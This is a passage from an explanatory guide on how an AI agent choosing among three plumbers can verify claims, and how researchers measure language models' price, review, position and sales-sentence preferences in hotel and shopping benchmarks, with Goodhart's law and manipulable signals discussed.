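| Local award | A and three directories | Nobody yet | Compares the directory entries and finds the organisation that gave the award |
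| 98.7% satisfaction | A | Nobody yet | Asks how many customers answered, and who asked them |

A's 98.7% satisfaction rate can't come from its 40 reviews, because each customer would count for 2.5%, so the rate could be 97.5% or 100% but nothing in between. The smallest sample that gives 98.7% after rounding is 74 satisfied customers out of 75. A may have run its own survey, in which case it can easily say how many people took part. Unless it does, the agent should leave the figure out of the comparison.

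The three directories that list the award may have copied it from A's website. Suppose nine of the ten names, dates and numbers in one entry also appear on that website. The entry's novelty is 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.4, so it is probably a copy. If the other two entries are similar, all three count as A's own statement. The award may still be genuine, and the agent can check the organiser's list of winners. It should also find out how the organiser chose them, since some awards go to any firm that pays a fee.

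If the manufacturer lists A as an approved installer, the agent can record that the manufacturer confirmed the approval. Approval alone doesn't show that A installs heaters well, because some manufacturers may require a training course and others only a minimum number of purchases. The agent should tell the user what the approval requires, or that it couldn't find out.

If A then writes that it has emailed its insurance certificate, the agent should record who sent the document but leave the "who checked it" entry unchanged until the insurer confirms the policy. The certificate could be out of date or a convincing fake made with software.

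The agent should apply the same labels to B and C. It has read their licence records, but it may have only their own claims that they are insured. If it examines A's website closely and accepts the others' claims without checking, A will have more entries marked unverified only because the agent looked harder at A.

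## Hotel bookings and product listings used to measure an agent's preferences

Once the agent has labelled its facts about A, B and C, it still has to choose. Suppose A charges $1,400 for the full job and B charges $1,700, and the agent has checked B's licence record but not yet A's. How heavily it weighs a checked licence against a $300 saving depends on the AI model it runs on. The model's stated reasons are an unreliable guide to that weighting.

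Researchers instead give a model many choices with varying details, and work out from its picks how heavily it weighs each detail. Nobody seems to have published such a test for plumbers. The most detailed results are for hotel rooms, and others cover headphones, coffee machines and Amazon listings.

### From bookings to weights

*PriceBench* tests 28 models on booking a room in New York City. Its 3,600 tasks use 179 real hotels. Half the tasks offer two rooms and half offer three. Each room has a price, a star rating, a review score and details such as free cancellation. The same two hotels appear together four times, each time with new prices and slightly different review scores. Every model sees each task twice, the second time with the options swapped.

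The main analysis uses the two-room tasks and a logit model, which is a formula for the probability of choosing one option over another:

$$\Pr(A) = \sigma\big(c + f(p_A) - f(p_B) + (\mathbf{x}_A - \mathbf{x}_B)\cdot\boldsymbol{\gamma}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\Pr(A)$ is the probability that the model books room A, the first room listed. The nightly prices are $p_A$ and $p_B$, and the function $f$ converts a price into its effect on the choice. The lists $\mathbf{x}_A$ and $\mathbf{x}_B$ hold the rooms' other attributes, and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ holds a weight for each attribute. The constant $c$ captures any tendency to book the first room regardless of price or other attributes. The function $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability, with a total of 0 giving 50%.

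In one version of the formula, $f(p) = \beta \ln p$, where $\beta$ is the price weight and is negative if higher prices make the model less likely to book. A logistic regression finds the values of $c$, $\beta$ and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ that best fit the model's bookings.

Two hypothetical rooms differ only in price and review score. A costs $300 and scores 8.4 out of 10, while B costs $250 and scores 8.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a price weight of −7.02 and a review weight of about 3.0. Ignoring list position, A's total relative to B's is 3.0 × 0.4 − 7.02 × ln(300/250) = −0.08, so GPT-5.4 would book A about 48% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for four other models.

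| Model | Price weight | Review weight | Chance of booking the $300 room | Willingness to pay for one review point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | −5.71 | 1.6 | 40% | $68 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | 3.0 | 48% | $107 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | 4.0 | 69% | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 | 4.9 | 82% | $500 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 | 3.3 | 76% | $1,071 |

The last column comes from a ratio of weights. One extra review point adds the review weight to the total. Raising a $250 price by a small amount *d* subtracts about $|\beta| \times d/250$. The two cancel out when

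$$d = \frac{\text{review weight}}{|\beta|} \times \$250$$

which for GPT-5.4 is 3.0/7.02 × $250, or about $107. The ratio is needed because a model that chooses more consistently has larger weights on everything. Phi-4 Mini is less likely than GPT-5.4 Nano to book the $300 room, although it will pay more for quality, because its choices depend less on what the rooms offer.

The dollar figures are rates for small changes, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting how much a model would actually spend. If the formula held for a whole review point, GPT-5.4 would pay about $134 extra and Phi-4 Mini roughly $18,000, which is far above any price in the test.

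### How much models pay for better reviews

Willingness to pay for an extra review point varied about 16-fold across the 20 models for which *PriceBench* could estimate it well. More capable models chose more consistently, but neither a model's capability nor the company that made it predicted whether it leaned towards price or quality. The three versions of GPT-5.4, for example, did not all lean the same way. On identical two-room tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

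Some models also preferred slightly higher prices to the very lowest. GPT-5.4 Nano preferred rooms priced in the second-cheapest tenth to those in the cheapest tenth, even after *PriceBench* accounted for the rooms' other attributes. It may have treated a very low price as a sign of poor quality. An agent that judged plumbers this way would hesitate over A's original $900 quote without having checked anything.

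All 20 models seem to value reviews more than people do. Studies of how review scores affect posted hotel prices suggest that a point is worth about $2 to $22 on a $250 room, and studies of real bookings put it between $0 and about $61. The median model would pay $269. But these studies measured different things, and nobody has collected people's choices on the *PriceBench* tasks. People also spend their own money, whereas the models in the test lost nothing by booking a more expensive room.

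*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison by giving models choices built from the same room attributes as a 2015 study of hotel guests in Hong Kong. Guests were willing to pay HK$437 for access to the hotel's club, while Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay HK$849, GPT-4o HK$1,349 and Llama 3.3 70B HK$1,874. But guests would pay HK$771 for a harbour view, and the models only HK$116 to HK$511. The models therefore don't overspend on everything, and an agent that matches its user's taste on one attribute may be far off on another.

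### What a certificate adds to a hotel's chances

The hotel attribute most like a tradesperson's licence is a certificate from an outside body. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, included such a certificate in a test of 12 models. In the main experiment, each model made 3,024 choices, each among five invented hotels. The researchers set every attribute at random, independently of the others, so they could measure its effect by comparing how often models chose hotels with and without it.

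| Change to the hotel | Effect on its chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 percentage points |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 points |
| Eco-certificate | +11.6 points |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points |
| Latest review from 3 days ago instead of 11 months | +1.6 points |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 points |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 points |

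Baig and colleagues converted these effects to dollars by dividing each by the effect of price. A hotel lost 30 points when its price rose by $120, or a quarter of a point per dollar, so a certificate worth 11.6 points offsets about $46 a night. This assumes that every dollar has the same effect, but the hotel lost 21.4 points over the first $60 of the increase and only 8.7 over the second. The certificate is worth about $33 at the first rate and about $80 at the second.

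Hotel guests in earlier studies treated eco-certificates as a minor attribute, while the models on average ranked the certificate third. The certificate's effect varied widely between models, from 0.2 points in one to 29.9 in another. If models vary as much in how they treat a plumber's licence, two agents could read the same licensing-board record and one would practically ignore it.

The models' explanations only partly reflected these weights. Attributes that appeared more often in a model's explanations tended to matter more, but the hotel's brand appeared in 55% of one model's explanations despite having almost no effect on the panel's choices. The order of the list affected the models' choices but appeared in fewer than 1% of explanations.

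### How list position affects the choice

Five of the 28 models in *PriceBench* booked the first room listed 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever ordered the list largely determined their choice. All five were small models with public weights, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, though some equally small models did compare the rooms. *PriceBench* therefore left these five out of its estimates of price and quality weights.

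Larger models can be biased in less obvious ways. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, in shuffled order. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose products on the right. The models still preferred particular positions when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

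In this test, too, a ratio of weights gives the price of a good position. Claude Sonnet 4's weight on the top row was 1.224 and its weight on the logarithm of price was −1.623, so a product that moved up a row could raise its price by

$$e^{1.224/1.623} - 1 \approx 113\%$$

without losing sales to this model. The same move was worth only about 17% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A label reading "Overall Pick" was worth 92% to Claude Sonnet 4 and 138% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances. A home services site that awards its own badges to plumbers could therefore have a lot of influence over an agent's choice.

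Later tests mostly found smaller position effects. In the hotel test by Baig and colleagues, first place was worth about $12 a night on average, and position barely affected most models' choices. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the first hotel had an advantage of about 26 percentage points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price to models that responded strongly to price, but 14% to GPT-4o mini. The tests used different layouts and models, so they don't show that position bias is fading.

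A model's bias can also change without warning. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. A measurement is therefore valid only for the version the researchers tested.

### What a sales sentence is worth

The tests so far varied facts about a product. *A Cue's Hidden Price* instead measures the effect of a single sales sentence, such as "Only a few left in stock", with a method called price-equivalent auditing. The researchers take two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and add the sentence to one of them. They then raise that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. The price-equivalent is the price increase at which the model chooses the product with the sentence half the time.

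Each product appears with the sentence equally often and is listed first equally often, so neither the product nor its position can explain the result. The full audit includes 113,472 trials with seven models, and the products are headphones and coffee machines. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

Price-equivalents can differ widely between sentences that look almost equally persuasive when prices are equal. In six of the headphone conditions, GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% for "Only a few left in stock" to 21.4% for "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers". On $130 headphones, the first sentence offsets about $2 and the second about $28.

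Choice rates hide this difference because they can't go above 100%. When two products are otherwise the same, even a slight advantage decides the choice. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a sentence adds *s* to a product's total in the logit formula and each 1% of extra price subtracts 1. At equal prices, a product with an *s* = 5 sentence is chosen 99.3% of the time and one with an *s* = 20 sentence practically always, a difference of about one choice in 144 trials. But a 5% higher price cancels the effect of the first sentence, while it takes a 20% higher price to cancel the effect of the second.

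Choice rates can even rank sentences in the wrong order. Two product descriptions stated the same fact, one as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the first product only 72% of the time, while it chose the product with the low-stock sentence 95% of the time. Yet the "keep it" wording had a price-equivalent of 22.3%, about 14 times that of the low-stock sentence.

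The audit included an expert endorsement, the kind of claim a plumber might put on a website. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, where "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%. GPT-4o gave more weight to relevant expertise, but it had no way to check whether any expert had recommended the product.

B's price of $1,700 is 21.4% higher than A's $1,400 for the same job. If the headphone results carried over to plumbing, a single claim to be the best seller would be enough to offset A's price advantage.

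A large price-equivalent can also mean that price has little effect on a model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two otherwise identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more. Some sentences still swayed this model when the product they described cost more than twice as much as the other, but that is weak evidence that the sentences were especially persuasive. Before comparing models, a tester should check how each responds to price alone. The audit also used only six pairs of products in each category, so the exact percentages are less certain than the number of trials suggests.

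### How instructions and wording change the weights

If a model's default priorities don't suit the user, an instruction may change them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports how models chose between real Amazon sellers offering the same product. The sellers differed in price, delivery time, ratings and number of reviews. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. A similar instruction about delivery raised its choice of the faster seller from 53.9% to 69.3%.

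Instructions helped, but GPT-4.1 Nano still passed over the cheapest seller in three cases out of ten. Among the other models, Mistral Nemo initially gave more weight to ratings, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave more to price. All of them gave more weight to price and ratings than Amazon's method of picking a default seller does, which strongly favours products that Amazon sells or ships itself.

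These percentages are harder to interpret than weights from a randomised test. On a real site, the cheapest seller may also have the best rating, in which case you can't tell from a tally of choices whether the model chose on price or rating. Similarly, if a list runs from cheapest to most expensive, a model that always picks the first offer will appear to prefer low prices. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to prefer low prices in the Amazon test, but it was one of the five models that followed list position in *PriceBench*.

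Telling a model what to prioritise appears to work better than telling it what to ignore. In a separate test by Khan and colleagues, an instruction not to favour any news source barely reduced models' bias towards certain outlets. Allouah and colleagues likewise found that the instruction "ignore position" did little to reduce position effects.

An instruction can also backfire. When *PriceBench* asked six models to book for a "value-conscious client", all of them became willing to pay more for a better review score. The amount GPT-5.4 Mini would pay rose from $212 to $427. The models may have read "value" as quality for money, whereas a user who asks for a good-value plumber may mainly want a low bill. Letting models reason before answering lowered the amount in all five models tested this way, and Phi-4 Mini's fell from $1,020 to $147. The ranking of the models changed less across these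 variations than the dollar amounts did.

Information about the user can make a model's preferences extreme. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini 3.1 Pro's implied value for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night. When they described a student on a tight budget, the model chose the cheaper room every time. An agent that knows a landlord or an insurer is paying for the water heater might similarly give too little weight to price.

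The length of a description matters too. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the hotel club's description cut the amount Llama 3.3 70B would pay for access from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Some of the drop may be reasonable, since a club with breakfast is worth more than one that might not serve any. But B's itemised quote could gain an advantage just from being longer, which is another reason to put all the quotes in the same format.

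An agent's preferences may also not fit a single set of weights. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, they should be willing to pay $20 to swap the second for the first. The models' estimates broke rules like this one, and the researchers concluded that no single utility function could represent them faithfully. The study tested estimates rather than bookings, but it is a reason to treat fitted weights as a summary of how a model chose in one set of tasks.

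### The same test with plumbers

A hotel card is much simpler than the information an agent has about a plumber. The facts on it are true, the options are easy to compare, and the guest will soon find out whether the room is clean. A test for tradespeople would need to include the differences that matter in hiring one, such as who checked the licence. It could give the agent three invented plumbers at a time, with details drawn at random from a table like this:

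| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Licence | The agent has read an active, matching record; the website shows a number that nobody has checked; no number |
| Time to first reply | Two minutes; five hours; one day |
| Price for the same job | $1,200; $1,400; $1,700 |
| Rating | 4.2; 4.6; 4.9 |
| Number of reviews | 6; 40; 180 |
| Sales sentence | None; "Recommended by plumbing experts" |

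Drawing each value independently produces some unlikely profiles, such as a plumber with 180 excellent reviews and no licence number. The test needs these profiles because if well-reviewed plumbers always had a checked licence, the tester couldn't tell whether the agent was responding to the reviews or the licence. The tester should also list the plumbers in random order, then repeat each task with them in a different order. Baig and colleagues calculated that about 3,000 choices per model were enough to detect most effects of two or three percentage points.

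Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent's weight on the logarithm of price is −3. A checked licence adds 0.6 to a tradesperson's score compared with an unchecked licence number, and a two-minute reply adds 0.9 compared with a reply the next day. The agent would then accept a price 22% higher for the checked licence ($e^{0.6/3} - 1$) and 35% higher for the fast reply. On a $1,400 job, that is about $310 for the licence and $490 for the fast reply.

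The logit formula assumes that enough of one attribute can make up for a lack of another. An agent may instead follow a fixed rule, such as never booking a plumber without a licence number. No finite weight then fits its choices, as happened when Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheaper room for the student. So before fitting weights, the tester should count how often the agent books a plumber without a licence number. If the count is zero, the tester should report that instead of a weight.

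The tester should also vary the user's situation, with a heater dripping into a bucket in one version and a burst tank in another. An agent that pays $490 for a fast reply in both cases isn't responding to urgency. Because all three plumbers appear together, this test measures only how the agent weighs a stated reply time. To measure first-proposal bias, the tester would have to send the quotes one by one, as in the simulated contractor market.

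A price-equivalent test could show whether the agent treats a checked fact differently from a claim. The tester would give it two matching $1,400 quotes and add a line to one of them, either "The agent read this plumber's active licence at the state board today" or "The plumber says it has an active licence". The tester would then raise that quote's price until the agent chose it half the time. If that took an increase of $300 with the first line and $280 with the second, the agent gives almost no extra weight to having checked. The comparison would still be useful if the dollar amounts changed with the prompt, as long as the rest of the prompt was the same for both lines.

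The tester could repeat the experiment with small changes to the layout to see how much presentation affects the results. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) did this for flights, estimating the value of travel time under all 64 combinations of six formatting changes. If the agent values a plumber's checked licence at $300 in one layout and $50 in another, the tester should report the range.

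None of these methods shows whether a weight is right, because a logit model can fit sensible and foolish choices equally well. To judge the agent, the tester also needs to know which plumber a careful person would choose from the same information. The forced choice is also a limitation, because a careful person might decline all three plumbers or ask to see a licence before deciding. A better version would let the agent do the same.

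## How much weight to give a signal that sellers can game

An agent that would pay $310 extra for a plumber with a checked licence and $490 extra for one who replies fast has clear but possibly bad priorities. The right weight for a signal depends on how often it accompanies sound work. It also depends on how plumbers will respond once they learn that agents reward it, which past data can't show.

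### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. People usually shorten this to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and an agent looking for a plumber can run into all of them.

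Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A rating reflects both quality and luck, so an agent that picks the highest-rated firm tends to pick one that has been lucky. If quality and luck contribute equally to the differences between firms' ratings, a plumber rated 0.2 stars above average is about 0.1 stars better than average. Plumber C's perfect score from six customers probably reflects a good deal of luck.

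Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the usual range no longer holds at the extremes. Among quotes between $1,500 and $1,800, the lower ones may well come from more efficient plumbers. A quote of $900 is more likely to come from someone who has left out part of the job, as A did.

In causal Goodhart, the agent's own action breaks the link between a signal and the quality it indicated. Suppose an agent has learned that plumbers who mention the permit do better work, so it starts asking every plumber to mention it, and they all do. The agent should still ask, because the job needs a permit, but the mention no longer helps it tell the plumbers apart.

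Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with different aims who exploits the proxy, such as a plumber who buys reviews. Waiting for more reviews reduces the noise in a rating but doesn't correct for a firm that keeps buying them, so the two problems need different remedies.

How badly a proxy fails depends on the size of its largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing a higher score still helps, though quality rises by less than the score does. If a few errors are enormous compared with the real differences in quality, a higher score among the top candidates can mean lower quality. Suppose 95 plumbers have honest ratings between 4.0 and 4.8, and five bad ones have bought ratings of 4.9. Ratings still correlate with quality across the town, but an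 agent that picks the top-rated plumber always gets a bad one.

### Proxies can fail without a cheat

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid residents for every rat's tail they delivered. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some people began to breed rats for the money. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses this story to introduce a general account of proxy failure that also covers biology and neuroscience. In this account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding others according to a proxy for that goal. When people hire plumbers through AI, the AI agent is the regulator, and it rewards the plumbers.

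According to John and colleagues, a proxy comes under pressure to fail when it both has consequences for those the regulator judges and can be raised in ways that don't serve the goal. They suggest that complex systems offer more such ways, but call this a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

A signal can become less useful even if no seller tries to game it. Suppose agents favour plumbers who reply quickly. Firms with a receptionist get more work and grow, while plumbers who work alone and can't reply during a job lose work and close. After a few years most plumbers reply quickly, although none of them changed their behaviour and the average quality of the work may not have improved.

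A signal can stay informative even when sellers try to game it, if it has a direct causal link to the goal or if whoever relies on a bad signal suffers for it. For example, a company that rewards its staff for the wrong thing may go bankrupt. The threat of such consequences is a weak safeguard for agents that book tradespeople, because few users will ever discover a badly fitted flue.

Replacing a failed proxy often starts another round of gaming, a cycle that John and colleagues call the proxy treadmill. Some of this has already happened on review sites. Amazon labelled reviews from people who had bought the product, and sellers began refunding those purchases. Yelp introduced badges for helpful replies, which software can now write. An agent's developer should therefore expect to re-estimate the weights regularly, but that isn't enough.

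### Why a gameable signal deserves less weight than its past record suggests

The main result of *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) is that a decision-maker who can commit to a rule should underuse data that people can manipulate. A small version of the paper's model shows why.

Let *η* be the rating that a plumber's real customers would give, and let *γ* be the plumber's gaming ability, meaning how readily they inflate that rating when it pays. Both are measured from the average, in standard deviations, and are unrelated to each other. The agent gives each plumber a score of *β* times the displayed rating, so *β* is the weight on the rating. Plumbers inflate more when the weight is higher:

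$$\text{displayed rating} = \eta + \beta\gamma$$

The agent wants its score to match *η*. Its error is

$$\beta(\eta + \beta\gamma) - \eta = \beta^2\gamma - (1-\beta)\eta$$

and the average squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The term $(1-\beta)^2$ is the cost of underusing the rating, and $\beta^4$ is the cost of gaming.

| Weight on the rating | Error from underuse | Error from gaming | Total |
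|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nobody had a reason to inflate ratings before agents used them, so an agent relying on data from that period would give ratings a weight of 1. Once plumbers respond by inflating their ratings, using that weight works no better than ignoring ratings.

A developer who notices the problem can collect new data and refit the weight. In this model, if the current weight is *β*, refitting gives a weight of $1/(1+\beta^2)$. Starting from 1, repeated retraining gives 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. The developer then has no obvious reason to change the weight, because it fits the data exactly.

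But a weight of 0.59 gives a total error about 9% smaller than 0.68 does. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 reduces the error from gaming by about twice as much as it increases the error from underuse.

The lower weight can also change which plumber ranks first. Suppose one plumber has an average genuine rating (*η* = 0) and a gaming ability of 1, while another has a genuine rating of 0.65 and never games. The gamer displays 0.68 and ranks first when the weight is 0.68, but displays 0.59 and ranks second when the weight is 0.59.

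A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to, because the reduced gaming makes the ratings more reliable. A developer who refitted the weight to new data would get 0.74, and using that weight would bring the gaming back. An automatic retraining system would raise the weight without anyone deciding to.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that plumbers differ in how much they game their ratings for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. If inflating a rating were easier for good plumbers in the way Spence's theory of signals requires, a high rating would still identify them. If bad plumbers game much more than good ones, the gap between their ratings narrows, so each remaining tenth of a star reflects a larger difference in quality. In some such cases the best weight is above 1, but still below the weight that retraining would converge to.

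### Which agents can commit to a lower weight

One household's agent can't influence how many reviews plumbers buy, so it should give reviews the weight that current data support. A company whose agents handle a large share of a town's enquiries can influence them, because plumbers will adapt to its rule. Frankel and Kartik make the same distinction between a dominant search engine, which can gain from underusing data, and one bank among many, which would only put itself at a disadvantage by doing so.

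They also conclude that the data that are easiest to manipulate should lose the most weight. For plumbers, reply speed should lose nearly all its weight, and recent reviews of small jobs should lose much of theirs. A licence record that the agent has read directly from the licensing board should keep most of its weight.

A field experiment in Kenya suggests that anticipating manipulation helps. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight gave 1,557 people an app that predicted characteristics such as income from how they used their phones. Some people could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as having a high income. When the researchers disclosed the app's prediction rule, standard methods lost 23% of their predictive performance on average. A method that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change lost about 8%.

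The researchers estimated how hard particular behaviours are to change by paying people to change them. Participants found it easier to change their number of outgoing calls and texts than incoming ones, and easier to change the average length of their calls than how much the lengths varied. Reviews are only loosely comparable, but a plumber can probably raise an average rating more easily than produce a natural-looking spread of reviews over six years.

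Keeping the weights secret is a weaker defence. Plumbers can work out much of the weighting by watching who gets the jobs, and marketing firms would sell that knowledge to those who can afford it.

### When rewarding a signal improves the work

Some things plumbers do to raise their scores are good for customers. A plumber who wants better reviews can buy them, or can turn up on time and fix leaks properly. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study how to design a score so that real improvement is the best way to raise it.

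In one published example, a review site ranks a restaurant by its reviews and its number of visitors. The restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both numbers. The same reasoning applies to a plumber with six spare hours a month and two scores, one from reviews and one from permit inspections. Suppose an hour spent arranging fake reviews adds 3 points to the review score, an hour spent keeping difficult jobs away from the inspector adds 3 points to the inspection score, and an hour of more careful work adds 2 points to each.

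If agents look only at reviews, six hours of faking them earns 18 points and six hours of careful work earns 12, so the plumber fakes reviews. If agents add the two scores together, cheating still earns at most 18 points, but careful work earns 24, even though it raises each score more slowly. With these numbers, careful work earns more only if reviews make up between a third and two-thirds of the total weight.

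No choice of weights can help if cheating is too efficient. With two scores, suitable weights exist only if

$$\frac{\text{gain in reviews from work}}{\text{gain in reviews from faking}} + \frac{\text{gain in inspections from work}}{\text{gain in inspections from cheating}} \geq 1$$

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. If careful work added only 1 point to each score, the sum would be 2/3 and the plumber would always do better by cheating. An agent's developer has little control over how quickly work improves a score, but a review site can make faking slower, for example by requiring proof of a large payment. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any score that rises with its inputs can encourage the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too, so a more complicated formula has no advantage here.

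A long record favours real work over gaming. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model in which improvements carry over to later rounds, while gaming has to be repeated in each one. A plumber only has to learn to size a flue correctly once, but has to keep buying reviews to look busy.

Strict cut-offs encourage gaming. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), those just short of a threshold choose manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail, over improvement, which is reliable but takes more effort. If agents consider only plumbers with at least 4.5 stars, a firm with 4.4 has a strong reason to buy a few reviews. It would gain less from them if the agent's score for a firm rose gradually with its rating. A cut-off makes more sense for something hard to fake, such as an active licence in the right class.

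### What happens when many agents share the same weights

Even sensible weights can cause trouble if every agent uses them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, July 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each hired a truck every day for 30 days. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and chose among 20 haulage firms, or carriers. They saw each carrier's price, rating, size and specialty, and named three in order of preference. If a carrier was full, the job went to the next one on the list. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity.

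The agents crowded onto one carrier on the first day, before any of them had experience of the market. In the standard version, the favourite received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. With the same set of carriers, all three companies' models had the same favourite, so mixing models did little to spread the demand. The agents made similar choices because they had the same information and similar preferences, not because they copied each other.

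Capacity limits then spread the choices across more carriers. The share of first choices going to the three most popular carriers fell from 79% on the first day to about 42% by the end of the month. Choosing at random would have given 18%. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended up in much the same position, so the spreading came mainly from full carriers turning jobs away. It left customers worse off, because average prices rose by about 80% and the benefit they got from each job halved.

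Telling the agents how much capacity each carrier had left worked much better. It reduced the top three carriers' share to 29%, from 46% in ten runs without it, and roughly doubled the customers' benefit. Most of the gain came from jobs that would otherwise have gone without a truck. Shuffling the list and showing each carrier's popularity had no clear effect.

Shorter lists also helped with two of the three companies' models. With OpenAI's, the top three carriers' share was at most 31% when each agent saw ten or fewer randomly drawn carriers, and 43% when it saw all 20. Much of this difference is mechanical, because agents can't all choose the favourite if some of them don't see it. With Claude, the top three's final share stayed between 25% and 31% at every list length.

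All 50 agents in this market had nearly identical instructions, and Ezaki and colleagues regard the crowding on the first day as an upper bound. Real agents will have different instructions and users. But a plumber has far less spare capacity than a haulage firm. If a cold night bursts pipes in 50 homes and 30 agents choose Plumber B, who can do four jobs a day, most of those 30 users will need another plumber. An agent should ask for B's next free appointment before ranking B first, and keep Plumber C as a backup until B confirms.

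Crowding also makes gaming more profitable, because the top firm gets so much of the work. In Frankel and Kartik's model, if plumbers inflate their ratings twice as much in response to a given weight, the best weight drops from 0.59 to about 0.42. A company that runs agents for half a town should therefore trust ratings less than one that runs only a few agents, even if both see the same reviews.

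### Combining the signals for the three plumbers

The agent can now combine what it knows about A, B and C. Suppose two plumbers in three are sound, so the odds before looking at any signals are 2 to 1. The agent multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio for each signal. Every ratio below is invented, because nobody seems to have measured them for plumbers.

| | Plumber A | Plumber B | Plumber C |
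|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reviews | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Licence | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Price | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Final odds of sound work | 1.6 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Chance of sound work | 61% | 93% | 81% |

For A, the calculation is 2 × 1.0 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 0.6 = 1.58, and 1.58/2.58 is about 61%.

The reply gets a ratio of 1.0 for everyone because software can send it. A's reviews get 1.2 because A may have bought the recent ones, while B's six-year record keeps a high ratio. One way to reduce the weight of a suspect signal is to raise its usual ratio to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means ignoring the signal. If ratings as high as A's once justified a ratio of 2.5, a power of 0.2 reduces it to 1.2.

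A's licence number gets 1.1 because the agent still hasn't looked it up. B and C get 2.0, higher than the 1.4 used earlier for simply holding a licence, because their licence records are active and match the firm's name and the type of work. A's price counts against it because the first quote left out $500 of necessary work, and B's counts in its favour because B listed everything from the start.

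The most likely plumber to do sound work isn't always the best value, so the agent also needs the prices. A's price for the full job is $1,400. B charges $1,700, and suppose C has confirmed that its $1,600 covers the same work. If unsound work costs the user $1,200 to repair on average, the expected costs are:

| | Price | Expected repairs | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber A | $1,400 | 39% of $1,200 = $464 | $1,864 |
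| Plumber B | $1,700 | 7% of $1,200 = $86 | $1,786 |
| Plumber C | $1,600 | 19% of $1,200 = $222 | $1,822 |

B comes first, but only by $36 over C and $78 over A. With guesses this rough, the agent should tell the user that the choice is close. If the average repair cost less than about $950, A would be the cheapest choice. If it cost $4,000, as in the earlier examples, B would beat A by about $960.

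Looking up A's licence number takes a minute and could also change the decision, so the agent should do it before booking. If the board's record matched, A's licence ratio would rise from 1.1 to 2.0 and its chance of sound work to 74%. A's expected cost would fall to about $1,709, less than B's. For a user who fears $4,000 of damage, B would still be the better choice even after a match, because it would be about $450 cheaper on average.

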